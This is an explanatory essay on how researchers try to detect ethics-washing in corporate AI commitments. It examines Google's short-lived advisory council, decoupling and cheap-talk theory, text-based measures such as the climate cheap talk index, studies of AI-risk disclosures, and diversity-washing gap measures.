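# Detecting ethics-washing in corporate responsible AI commitments

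## What is ethics-washing, and what have companies promised about AI?

Ethics-washing is making public ethical commitments to gain a good reputation without doing what they describe. The term is modeled on "greenwashing", which means presenting a company's environmental record as better than it is. It came into wide use around 2018 and 2019, when large technology companies were publishing principles for developing artificial intelligence (AI) ethically and critics doubted that the principles changed anything. The commitments are public statements about how a company will develop or use AI: lists of principles, pledges to governments, and rules for testing and releasing dangerous models. Outsiders can read these statements but see little of the conduct behind them, and they find it hardest to establish whether a company behaves differently because of what it promised.

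### Google's advisory council

An early and much-discussed case is the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which Google announced on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Google executive Kent Walker (2019) named eight members and planned four meetings that year, with a public report on the discussions. The members would consider hard cases, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, under the AI principles that Google had published in June 2018.

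The council lasted nine days. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew within the first week, writing that it was not the right forum for him. On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding the removal of another member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They accused Google of valuing "proximity to power" over the wellbeing of trans people and immigrants, Kowitt (2019) reported in *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council*. The Oxford philosopher Luciano Floridi, also a member, backed the campaign but did not resign, according to The Register (2019). By 4 April more than 2,400 employees had signed a petition against James, according to O'Brien and Lerman in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. Google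 dissolved the whole council that day, before it had met.

While the employees objected to the council's members, specialists outside Google mostly objected that it could only advise. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness wanted a body with the authority to reject projects. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute asked for published selection criteria and clearly stated responsibilities, without which the public could not tell whether the council was giving moral guidance or just approving Google's decisions. By December, Karen Hao's *In 2020, let’s stop AI ethics-washing and actually do something* (2019), also in MIT Technology Review, cited the council as the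 "most acute example" of ethics-washing because it had no veto over questionable projects.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, read the same facts differently in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (2019). She wrote that Google had an internal policy on face recognition and wanted the members to "stress test" it at their first meeting. It had picked people who would speak bluntly and who knew things its own staff did not, and nobody had meant them to control the company. After the dissolution, she wrote, Google presumably still had its untested policy. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, told O'Brien and Lerman that such initiatives were on the whole a positive step "rather than a fig leaf", but that the proof lay in the implementation.

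Bryson has a point about the wording. Walker's announcement promised "diverse perspectives to inform our work" but no veto, so a council that only advised would have kept the promise as written. The critics were judging the impression the announcement gave, that Google was submitting its hardest decisions to outside scrutiny. Because the council never met, nobody learned whether Google would have changed its face recognition policy on the members' advice. Knowing that would have given both sides far better evidence than they had.

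Google had set up the council partly because of an earlier staff revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse images with AI, possibly to make drone strikes more accurate. After the protests, Kowitt writes, Google said that it would not renew the contract and published its AI principles. The company did change its conduct, but the principles were not the cause, because employees had already forced the decision.

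### Greenwashing, AI washing and machinewashing

Writers often use several related terms interchangeably. The parent term, greenwashing, dates from 1986, when the biologist Jay Westerveld used it to describe hotels that asked guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet. According to Seele and Schultz's *From Greenwashing to Machinewashing* (2022), the hotels' actual aim was to reduce their laundry bills.

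AI washing is when a company overstates how much, or how well, it uses AI. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025), in *AI-washing*, give the example of Coca-Cola, which claimed in 2023 to have created a drink with AI but offered no real explanation of how. (Journalists in 2026 also use the term for employers who blame layoffs on AI.) A false claim about using AI is deceptive, but it makes no promise about ethics. Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla extend the term to companies that hide their use of AI, and they tested both deceptions on 401 Americans. Each participant read what a fictitious health insurer claimed about its use of AI, then what it really did. Participants judged an insurer that falsely denied using AI more harshly than one that denied it truthfully, but they judged an insurer that exaggerated its use of AI no more harshly than one that described its use honestly. The experiment covered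 only this one scenario and did not test exaggerated claims about ethics.

As an example of ethics-washing, Seele and Schultz cite a newspaper report that business leaders at the 2019 World Economic Forum praised "human-centered AI" in public but told other managers in private that they were racing to automate their own workforces. Business ethicists prefer the broader term machinewashing, which Seele and Schultz define as a strategy of misleading behaviour about ethical AI. It may work through words, pictures, omissions or the AI system itself. Ethics-washing requires a commitment that the company fails to meet, but a company whose chatbot passes for a human can be machinewashing even if it has never published a principle.

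Seele and Schultz adapted their model from research on greenwashing and noted where the analogy fails. The model starts with outside pressure on companies, which includes scrutiny from activists and the press, and unsettled law. Companies respond because they want a good reputation, legitimacy, an advantage over competitors, or continued control of their data and algorithms. They then mislead in one or more of the ways below. If this works, they gain an ethical image and, often, lighter regulation.

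| Way of misleading | Greenwashing example | Machinewashing example |
|---|---|---|
| Words | "Eco-friendly", with no stated meaning | "Trustworthy AI", with no stated meaning |
| Images | Flowers blooming from an exhaust pipe | A show robot that looks more capable than it is |
| Omission | Presenting a compulsory clean-up as voluntary | Not telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot |
| The AI system itself | No counterpart | An update that quietly changes what the system is used for |
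| Symbolic action | Efficient light bulbs from a factory that pollutes rivers | An ethics committee that depends on management for its funding |
| Lobbying | Green advertising while legislators debate a new law | Paying for academic research that suits the company |

Machinewashing differs from greenwashing in ways that make it harder to detect. An oil spill is visible to anyone, while a biased algorithm or a data leak may go unnoticed. The code is usually secret, and a company can change it overnight. Greenwashing also had dedicated watchdogs, including charities and government agencies, but Seele and Schultz found few equivalents for AI in 2022. Their model describes what companies could do, but it includes no data on how often they do it. They also define machinewashing as a "strategy", which implies intent and makes the definition difficult for outsiders to apply.

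### From talk to action to outcome

Sociologists had an explanation for empty policies long before anyone wrote AI principles. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) started from the fact that researchers repeatedly found broken rules and unimplemented decisions in organisations. This was puzzling because the standard theory held that organisations have formal structures (departments, policies, procedures) to coordinate work efficiently.

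Meyer and Rowan argued that society comes to regard certain structures as the mark of a proper organisation. A firm that adopts them gains legitimacy and is more likely to survive, even if they do not help with the work, and often they hinder it. The firm can keep both its legitimacy and its efficiency by letting daily work diverge from the formal structure, and by trusting staff in "confidence and good faith" instead of inspecting them. This is called decoupling, and it does not require anyone to lie. Managers may set up an ethics office, as they did a personnel department, because companies like theirs are expected to have one.

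Scholars use the term policy-practice decoupling for cases where a firm adopts a policy but does not carry it out. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that attention to this gap had obscured another, between means and ends, which they considered more common and more consequential. As demands for accountability and transparency grow, organisations come under pressure to do what their policies prescribe. Many comply but do not achieve the promised result, because it was unclear from the start how the prescribed activity would serve its purpose. The consequences, in their account, include increasingly complicated internal structures, permanent reform, and resources diverted from the organisation's core goals. Research on corporate social responsibility has had to adjust to this distinction. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges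 scholars to study how companies' activities affect society and the environment, as well as whether companies carry them out.

The two forms of decoupling are breaks in a chain that runs from talk to action to outcome. Suppose a company states that its hiring software will treat men and women alike (talk). Its engineers test every version for differences between the sexes and hold back the versions that fail (action), and equally qualified women get interviews as often as men do (outcome). If the engineers never run the tests, policy is decoupled from practice. If they run the tests faithfully, but on data that look nothing like the real applicants, and women still get fewer interviews than equally qualified men, means are decoupled from ends.

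A company's actions can also match its commitment when the commitment had no effect. The engineers might have run the same tests without any public statement, because a customer demanded them or because a court might. A researcher who finds a match has therefore shown consistency, but not that the promise influenced anyone.

### Principles, pledges and safety frameworks

The first commitments were general principles. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements of AI principles from companies, governments and others. Two were published in 2014 and 16 in 2018. A typical principle is that AI "should be socially beneficial" or should treat all people fairly. According to The Intercept (2019), Microsoft published its principles in January 2018, Facebook announced a commitment to ethical AI and a tool for finding bias in May, Google followed with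 its own practices in June, and IBM released a bias-checking tool in September. This clustering is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's theory that firms copy whatever has become the mark of a respectable company, but also with sincere responses to the scandals over data, elections and military contracts in the same months.

Pledges to governments followed in July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made a set of commitments to the White House. They promised to test models for dangers before release, protect them against theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. These commitments were specific enough for researchers to score the companies on them later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further. They promised to publish the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a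 model they could not keep below those thresholds. Both pledges were voluntary, and neither set a penalty for companies that broke it.

The third kind of commitment is the safety framework, a developer's own set of rules linking a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it must have. Anthropic published the first prominent one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and every signatory of the Seoul pledge then agreed to produce one. For instance, if tests show that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, the company must put specified protections in place before releasing it. Because the rules take this if-then form, outsiders can ask whether the condition arose and whether the company then did what it had written. The main weakness is that the company writes the rules, usually runs the tests, and can revise the text.

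Economists have a pair of ideas for comparing promises like these. Cheap talk is a statement that costs little to make and little to break. A principle of fairness with no definition of fairness is about as cheap as talk gets, since no one can point to the moment when the company broke it. A costly signal is an act that an insincere firm would find too expensive to imitate. Let *B* be what a company gains if the public believes it sincere, *C*ₛ the cost of the act to a sincere company and *C*ᵢ the cost to an insincere one. The act tells the two apart when

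*C*ₛ < *B* < *C*ᵢ.

A sincere company then gains from taking the action, while an insincere one loses. If making a statement places almost no burden on either kind of company, every company makes it and the audience learns nothing from it.

Expense alone therefore proves little about a company's intentions. The Intercept notes that in January 2019 Facebook gave $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre in Munich. The grant cost Facebook the same whether or not it meant to change its products. Giving outsiders the power to stop a launch reveals more, because a company gives up more by granting that power if it intends to launch products the outsiders would stop. Gregory's demand for a council that could refuse projects was, in these terms, a demand for a costly signal.

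### What a charge of washing must establish

People who accuse companies of ethics-washing do not agree on what the term means. *How can we know if you are serious*, a philosophical paper on corporate ethics offices, reviewed existing definitions and found a common pattern in which a company signals a commitment to ethics and something else is wrong. Some writers say the problem is behaviour that falls short of the signal, while others say it is the motive. Green's definition includes the purpose of defusing criticism and resisting regulation. Ben Wagner, a researcher in Vienna who helped bring the term into use, also includes a purpose in his definition, and described the practice to O'Brien and Lerman as a way of avoiding regulation. The philosophical paper defines ethics-washing by behaviour because outsiders can observe it. It does not specify how closely behaviour must match the signal,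 which is the point of disagreement in many real disputes.

A charge of ethics-washing requires a gap between a company's commitments and its conduct, and a benefit to its reputation. Some definitions also require intent. A company that behaves badly but never advertised its ethics is not ethics-washing. A gap can be shown only if the promise was definite and someone can see what the company did. Evidence of a benefit comes from the reactions of customers, investors, employees or regulators. Intent usually stays hidden unless internal documents or former employees reveal it.

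Google's council is treated as a textbook case of ethics-washing, but it meets this standard poorly. The gap between promise and practice is arguable, since Google promised to take advice but cancelled the council before receiving any. Google didn't benefit, because it looked worse after those nine days than before. Its intentions are unknown. The episode could still be called a failed attempt at ethics-washing, but that charge would rest entirely on intent, the element with the least evidence.

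Honest failure produces the same gap between policy and practice. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. They found that firms under identical pressures departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes deliberate and sometimes arose without anyone planning it. If an AI company's policy team promised a test that its engineers had never heard of, the gap would be unplanned, but from outside the company would look just like one that never meant to run the test. The two may differ in whether they put people and money into keeping the promise, and whether they repaired the failure once someone pointed it out.

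Some scholars go further and defend the gap between what companies say and what they do. The Danish organisation researchers Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued in 2013 that companies' statements about social responsibility are often "aspirational talk", which announces an ideal the company has not reached and can help move its conduct towards that ideal. In its strongest form, the argument is that no company knows at the outset how to build fair or safe AI, so a company that may only talk about what it already does cannot commit publicly to doing better. A stated ideal gives employees and critics a standard to hold management to. If outsiders treat every gap as hypocrisy, prudent companies will promise less, and the least ambitious firms will have the cleanest records.

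The 2019 protest lends this some support. The employees' letter held Google to its own stated commitments, arguing that appointing James undermined the company's position on "AI ethics and fairness", and within days Google dissolved the advisory council. But the employees had unusual leverage (O'Brien and Lerman observe that Google's workers had won more changes than those at other technology firms), and the protest did not change any AI product. The argument also has a weakness that an insincere company can exploit. The company can leave an ideal with no deadline unmet indefinitely, and in the meantime legislators may conclude from it that they need not act.

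Still, the two readings predict different things. If making commitments leads companies to improve their conduct, the gap between words and deeds should narrow over the years, and faster where the commitment names a date or someone has the power to insist on it. If the commitments are ethics-washing, the gap should persist for as long as the company's reputation holds. A single comparison made soon after the promise cannot show which reading is right.

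## Can the wording of a commitment show that it is empty?

Outsiders can't see most of what a company does, so several groups of researchers have tried to judge companies' commitments by their text alone. They reason, plausibly, that a company that means to keep a promise can say what it will do, to which products and by when, while one that only wants the reputation has reason to stay vague. Researchers who study climate reporting turned this idea into a score, and others have since rated what companies write about AI in similar ways.

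### The cheap talk index

In *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024) define the cheap talk index as the share of a company's climate commitments that are vague. They wanted to apply it to thousands of long reports, so they trained a program to read them.

They began with a language model that had already learned general English, largely from web pages. They trained it further on about two million paragraphs about climate, half of them from news stories and the rest from research abstracts and company reports, and named the result ClimateBERT. From ClimateBERT they made classifiers, which are models that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories. One classifier finds the paragraphs of a report that concern climate. Another picks out those that state a commitment or describe an action,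 and a third labels each of these specific or non-specific. For each company and year, Bingler and colleagues then calculate

cheap talk index = non-specific commitments ÷ all commitments.

The wording of climate claims varies a great deal between sources, and companies can learn which words to use, so a list of keywords would have been simpler but less reliable. Suppose one company writes "We are committed to using AI fairly" and another writes "By June we will test our hiring software on male and female applicants and publish the results." The first commitment is non-specific and the second is specific, but a search for the word "fair" would find only the first.

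Because the index is the share of commitments that are vague, a company can score worse than a competitor despite making a larger number of specific promises. Suppose 26 of the 40 commitments in a bank's annual report are vague. Its score is 26 ÷ 40 = 0.65. A smaller competitor makes 4 commitments, 2 of them vague, and scores 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The competitor looks better, although the bank made 14 specific promises and the competitor made 2. The index also cannot assess a company that avoids criticism by making no commitments, because its score would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

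The index also gives every commitment the same weight. The bank could lower its score to 0.5 without changing anything it does about the climate, either by adding 12 specific promises about recycling office paper (26 ÷ 52) or by deleting 12 vague sentences (14 ÷ 28).

### What cheap talk went along with

Bingler and colleagues applied the index to 14,584 annual reports for 2010 to 2020 from the roughly 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World share index. They chose annual reports over sustainability reports partly because annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies a stronger reason to be accurate. In an article for investors, they reported that climate commitments grew by nearly 20% over the decade, while cheap talk grew by almost 80%. Financial companies increased their commitments by more than 150%, but their cheap talk rose by a little over 60%, less than the average.

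They then asked whether companies involved in three climate initiatives wrote less vaguely than others, comparing companies within the same sector and year and allowing for differences between countries. A company can declare support for the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which recommended what firms should report about climate risk. It can announce a target under the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks whether planned emissions cuts are in line with climate science. Or it can be one of the companies that Climate Action 100+, a group of investors, presses to act.

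Only the companies targeted by investors had less cheap talk. Their scores were 0.036 to 0.063 lower, or roughly four to six fewer vague commitments in every hundred. TCFD supporters scored 0.035 to 0.039 higher, although this link was weaker when the researchers looked only at 2017 to 2020. Science-based targets made no detectable difference in these comparisons.

This pattern fits the theory of costly signals. Declaring support for a set of recommendations requires almost nothing of a company, so companies with vague commitments can do it as easily as serious ones. Investors who own shares and return each year with questions are harder to satisfy. But the investors chose which companies to target, and those companies may have differed from others in ways the comparison did not account for. In the article for investors, Bingler and colleagues wrote that TCFD support "led to" more cheap talk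 and that being a target led to less, but their data show an association and cannot establish either effect.

The most important test was whether companies that used vaguer language also polluted more. Over the full period, the index had no significant link with growth in emissions. From 2017 to 2020, however, companies with higher scores increased their total emissions more, including emissions by suppliers and customers. For emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, the link appeared in only one of the two versions of the analysis. Researchers who try several periods and measures will sometimes find a link by chance, but the result for total emissions in the later years was strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation.

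Even so, the index explains little. In the full statistical model, the index, country, sector and year together accounted for about 7% of the variation in the growth of total emissions, and for less than 3% with the narrower measure. Using the index to guess which of two companies would pollute more would be only slightly better than tossing a coin.

Bingler and colleagues found a somewhat clearer connection between cheap talk and bad publicity. Companies that had attracted more negative environmental news had more cheap talk, as one would expect if they were trying to repair their reputations. Companies with more cheap talk in one year also had slightly more controversy in the next. Both results could have a common cause, such as visible pollution that a company has to keep explaining.

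A later study complicates the link with emissions. Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq (2025), in *Discourse vs emissions*, ran the ClimateBERT classifiers on recent reports from 828 companies listed in the United States. Larger companies and heavier emitters disclosed somewhat more commitments and more specific actions than their peers, although these did not consistently correspond to numerical targets. The researchers had expected heavy emitters to write generic commitments or none. Their study looked at how much a company emits, while Bingler and colleagues looked at how fast its emissions grow. A power company can have high but falling emissions and describe its plans in detail because investors and regulators demand it. Still, using vague wording to identify big polluters would have misclassified many of these firms.

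### Vague passages about AI

None of the work discussed here computes a cheap talk index for AI commitments. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) offers the nearest equivalent, a rating of how companies describe the *risks* of AI. It covers 9,821 annual reports published from 2020 to early 2026 by 1,362 UK-listed companies. A keyword filter extracted 24,189 passages that mentioned AI, each with the surrounding paragraphs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a large language model, then sorted the passages by type, such as a risk from AI, a use of AI or the name of a supplier, and rated how substantive each one was.

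The rating has three levels. For each one, the table gives Jaworski and Sutton's criteria and examples, and that level's share of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025.

| Level | What the passage contains | Example | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boilerplate | Nothing particular to the company | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | About 11% |
| 2. Moderate | A named area of risk, but no mechanism or remedy | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | 78.5% |
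| 3. Substantive | A specific mechanism, with concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets | £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a stated quarter | 10.4% |

In 2020, 2.8% of reports mentioned AI as a risk. In 2025, 41.2% did, but only 4.3% of all reports were rated substantive on the subject. The gap between these shares grew every year because many more companies began to mention AI risk, and they were about as vague as the companies already doing so. Since 2023, about a tenth of the reports that mention AI risk have been rated substantive each year, so the writing did not become emptier.

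The 4.3% figure also depends on a counting rule. Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the level that most of its risk passages reached, with ties going to the higher level. A report with five moderate passages and one detailed account of a safety control therefore counts as moderate. The share of reports with at least one substantive passage about AI risk must be at least 4.3%, and could be much higher.

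To check the language model, they compared its labels with a person's on 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The model found 97% of the passages that concerned AI risk (recall), and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk did concern it (precision). It was much worse at identifying which risks a passage described. Its agreement with the person averaged 0.33, where 1 means identical sets of labels. The score was low partly because the model assigned valid labels that the person had left out.

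This check has weaknesses that affect the main result. Only one person labelled the passages, so nobody knows how often two careful readers would have agreed. Jaworski and Sutton then reviewed each case where the person and the model differed and kept the label they judged correct. This procedure misses any error that the person and the model shared, and it may overstate the model's accuracy. All the passages came from large companies' 2023 and 2024 reports. Jaworski and Sutton give no accuracy figure for the three-level scale in their main text, and they describe the scale as an approximate indicator with a subjective boundary between moderate and substantive. The growth in mentions of AI risk is therefore much better established than the proportion of those mentions that is substantive.

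Companies in the United States show the same growth. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 Form 10-K filings, the annual reports that public companies must submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The share that discussed AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. About a quarter of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business.

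Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the AI passages of 50 companies closely, with two researchers coding each sentence. Companies wrote most about legal risks and about losing ground to competitors. The ten largest technology firms tended to attribute harm to society to other people's misuse of AI, and rarely acknowledged their own part in building the systems. The researchers found generic language common in every group of companies, but note that they could not systematically measure how common it was. Their work supports the British finding in general terms but cannot confirm its percentages.

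Both studies concern statements about risk, which are usually not promises. A company that tells investors that AI regulation may affect its obligations has not committed itself to any conduct. Vague risk statements show how companies write about AI when the law requires them to write something, so they are at best indirect evidence about the principles and pledges at issue in a charge of ethics-washing.

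### Counting commitments and counting words

Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell reviewed the financial, sustainability and AI reports of 25 technology companies and 25 others, as they stood in July 2025, in *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*. The review was for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups. They found a commitment to responsible AI, such as a set of principles, at 64% of the companies (88% of the technology companies and 40% of the rest). When companies described the effects of AI on people and society, they almost always did so without numbers. Only 10% of companies described any concerns raised by people outside the company.

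Allison-Hope and colleagues recorded whether a company covered a topic, not how well it did so, and included borderline cases. In their 64% figure, a one-line statement of principle therefore counts the same as a detailed policy. The lack of numbers is more informative, because if a company promises fair AI but publishes no measure of fairness, readers cannot follow its progress, whatever its intentions.

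*AI Disclosure Dynamics in Large Global Corporations* (Galani, Rotaru and Dumitru, 2026) examined 284 of the world's largest companies and found that the share mentioning AI in public reports rose from 64% in 2020 to 79% in 2024. The number of mentions had practically no correlation with changes in revenue, profit or employment over the same year (0.003, 0.066 and −0.017, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This suggests that how much a company talks about AI is a poor guide to how much AI has changed its business. The study has little bearing on ethical promises, because Galani and colleagues counted every kind of AI talk and put responsible AI in the same category as "edge AI", which means running AI on local devices.

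A word count can easily lead to a stronger conclusion than it supports, as *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) shows. The study collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of them (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. The word was more common in the company's research publications, where 31 of 180 used it. Wilfley and colleagues concluded that their results identified "significant ethics washing".

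The counts show that OpenAI preferred to talk about safety and risk. Wilfley and colleagues argue that this choice matters because a vocabulary of technical safety favours engineers' concerns over questions of justice and the views of the people AI affects. That is a reasonable argument about which problems get attention. But ethics-washing requires a gap between what a company promises and what it does, and they did not measure what OpenAI did. How often a company uses the word "ethics" does not show how it treats people. If anything, a company that avoids ethical language makes fewer claims that could turn out to be empty.

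Wilfley and colleagues' data also show why counting single words can mislead. Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017, when OpenAI was writing about reinforcement learning, a training method in which "policy" means a program's rule for choosing actions. The article that used "ethics" most often announced the appointment of a compliance officer, and the word appeared only in the title of his previous job at Uber. The researchers caught the first case by examining phrases containing the word, such as "policy gradient", and the second by reading the articles that mentioned ethics.

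Bernini, Ferretti and colleagues (2025) tried to measure machinewashing directly in *Measuring machinewashing under the corporate digital responsibility theory*. They compared how much information companies gave about the ethical effects of digital technology with how reliable that information was. A company that reported a great deal, little of it reliable, would be suspected of machinewashing. One improvement on the cheap talk index is that this method distinguishes companies that say little from those that talk constantly. But the researchers examined the reports of only ten Italian companies, each from a different industry, which is enough to try out the method but far too few to learn how common machinewashing is.

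Their work, like all work of this kind, was also limited because a statement's reliability depends on whether it matches the facts, and a reader who has only the report can judge that only by signs such as detail, consistency and references to outside sources. In an earlier study of what they called "digital ethicswashing", Bernini, Ferretti and La Rosa (2024) argued that outside experts should audit what companies report about AI.

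### From vague to insincere

Even if a classifier labeled every passage perfectly, a critic could infer that a vague company is insincere only if insincere companies write vaguely much more often than sincere ones do. If most sincere companies write vaguely too, vague wording is very weak evidence of insincerity.

A short calculation shows how little. Let *w* be the share of companies that are insincere, and let *v* be the share that write vaguely. By Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect, the probability that a vague company is insincere cannot be more than

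*w* ÷ *v*.

It reaches this limit only if every insincere company is vague. In the British reports that mentioned AI risk, *v* was about 0.9. Suppose the same were true of commitments, and that 30% of companies were insincere. Vagueness would then be so common that finding it in a company's commitment would raise the probability that the company was insincere from 30% to at most 33%.

Sincere companies have several reasons to be vague. Jaworski and Sutton suggest that boards may recognise a risk before they have the staff, data or procedures to describe it precisely. Specific statements may also expose a company to lawsuits or unsettle investors, and annual reports may encourage cautious, general language about any new risk. Jaworski and Sutton also raise a less flattering possibility, that companies mention AI to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. They do not claim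 to know which explanation is right.

The kind of document clearly affects what companies say about responsible AI. Allison-Hope and colleagues found commitments to responsible AI in the AI reports or policies of 52% of companies, but in the financial reports of only 30%. Some companies gave considerable detail in their AI reports that they left out of their reports to investors. Likewise, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no mention of dangerous AI capabilities in the 10-K filings they read closely, including those of Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft and Google had promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for dangers, but 10-K filings are for risks to the company and its investors, so the omission proves little about the promise. A researcher who reads only one kind of document may mistake its conventions for evidence of the company's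 character.

Yet the type of document cannot be the whole explanation, because British reports of the same kind were more concrete about using AI than about its risks. Among reports that described how the company used AI, 33.8% rated as substantive, against 10.4% of those that described AI's risks. Part of the difference is innocent, because a company can easily name a system it already runs, and naming a system counts towards the top rating. The rest could come from fear of lawsuits, weak risk management or a wish to sound responsible without acting, all of which would produce the same text.

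If vagueness came from inexperience, companies should become more specific as they learn. The substantive share has stayed near 10% since 2023, which counts against this. But the share of reports mentioning AI risk rose from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024, so many of the 2024 mentions came from companies new to the subject, and these may have hidden progress among the others. Following the same companies from year to year would show whether they become more specific.

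A change in British rules offers another test of why commitments are vague. For financial years that begin in 2026 or later, boards that follow the UK Corporate Governance Code must declare whether their most important internal controls worked. The requirement does not apply to companies on AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller firms. If companies under the new rule start describing their AI controls more concretely and AIM companies do not, then the earlier descriptions were vague partly because nobody had demanded more detail.

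AI principles are also hard to assess through text analysis because companies publish nearly identical ones. Hassani and colleagues found a similar convergence of style in climate reports, across sectors and company sizes, and interpreted this as a sign of imitation. If a sincere company and an insincere one both copy the standard wording, a classifier can't use that wording to tell them apart.

### When specific claims are empty

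Specific wording does not show that a commitment is sincere, either. A classifier will label "we tested all 40 of our models for bias last year" as specific whether the company tested forty models or none. The SEC has fined companies for false or misleading statements about AI, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, and in 2025 it brought a case against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company, over statements about its AI product. Those statements were about what the technology could do, which makes the cases AI washing rather than ethics-washing, but a company can invent an ethical safeguard just as easily.

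A specific claim may also be true and unimportant. A company could promise to train every employee in AI ethics by December, keep that promise, and go on selling the same biased product. The cheap talk index would rate this promise more favourably than a general announcement that the company meant to stop selling the product.

Companies also have a reason to learn which wording the classifiers rate well. Bingler and colleagues cite a 2021 working paper by Cao and colleagues, *How to talk when a machine is listening*, as evidence that companies already adjust their reports to the algorithms that process them. They give this as a reason to use a language model instead of keywords, since a model is harder to game with a few well-chosen words. However, anyone can download the ClimateBERT classifiers, and Jaworski and Sutton have published their code and instructions. Other researchers need this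 access to check the results. But a company's reporting team could also run a draft through the same program, find the passages rated as vague, and rewrite them until they pass, using a language model to do the rewriting in minutes.

None of these researchers shows that companies have worded their AI commitments to score well. But if investors or regulators began to act on such scores, companies would be strongly tempted to do so, and the scores would then measure how well companies write for a score. A specific sentence is a costly signal, risky for an insincere company to send, only if someone may later ask whether it is true.

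Specificity is therefore better used to find claims that can be checked. Jaworski and Sutton's example of a substantive passage names a sum of money, a number of systems and a date. A regulator, an auditor or a journalist could ask the company for its accounts, a list of the systems and evidence that it met the deadline. They could make no such request based on the sentence about regulation that "may affect our compliance obligations".

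## How do researchers compare what firms say with what they do?

A specific claim can be checked only against a record that the company did not write. A journalist checking a single claim can look for that record by hand. To learn whether companies in general do what they say, researchers need to measure, for thousands of firms, how much each one says about a value and how well it performs on it. The talk-conduct gap is the difference between these two measurements, each taken relative to other firms. The most thorough example concerns workforce diversity.

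### Diversity washing

In *Diversity Washing*, Baker, Larcker and colleagues (2024) compared what nearly all US public companies said about diversity with what they did from 2008 to 2021. They counted diversity-related words in about 1.4 million documents the companies filed with the SEC, using a dictionary of 989 terms taken from two university glossaries and the UN's development goals. Research assistants read sample sentences and removed words that usually meant something else, such as "equity", which in a financial report tends to mean the shareholders' stake. The average company used about seven of the terms in a year, and half used three or fewer.

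Conduct was harder to measure, because raters and investors usually cannot see the make-up of a company's workforce. Baker and colleagues bought estimates from Revelio Labs, a firm that collects online profiles and CVs. Revelio's software predicts each person's gender and ethnicity from their name and location, and gives extra weight to occupations whose members are less likely to have a profile. The researchers measured conduct as the share of a company's US employees who were women or non-white, which averaged 58%.

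Nobody can subtract 58% from seven words, so Baker and colleagues ranked the companies on each measure every year and gave them percentiles. Then

talk-conduct gap = talk percentile − diversity percentile.

A company at the 80th percentile for talk and the 30th for diversity scores +50. The highest possible score is +99, for a company that talks the most and has the least diverse workforce. Baker and colleagues call any company with a score above zero a "diversity washer".

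That label covers 49.9% of companies, and it would cover about half even if every company were honest or every company exaggerated. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that zero has no special meaning as a threshold. Average diversity talk rose fivefold over the period while workforces changed little, but ranking companies within each year removes that trend. Researchers can therefore use the gap to find companies that talk more than peers with similar workforces, but not to estimate how common washing is.

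Companies with more diverse workforces talked more about diversity, but workforce diversity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much they talked about it.

### What went with a larger gap

Baker and colleagues then estimated how companies with a positive gap differed from the rest, adjusting for industry, year, size and financial performance (see table).

| Outcome | Difference for companies with a positive gap | Average for all companies |
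|---|---|---|
| Rating from Refinitiv (0 to 1) | 0.047 higher | 0.49 |
| Rating from Sustainalytics (points) | 1.0 higher | 54 |
| Shares held by funds in a US association for sustainable investing | 0.058% of the company more | 0.26% |
| Shares held by funds with names such as "sustainable" or "impact" | 0.015% of the company more | 0.18% |
| Any penalty from the US job-discrimination regulator in a year | Odds 17% higher | 11.5% of cases |
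| A penalty specifically for discrimination | Odds 38% higher | 2.6% of cases |

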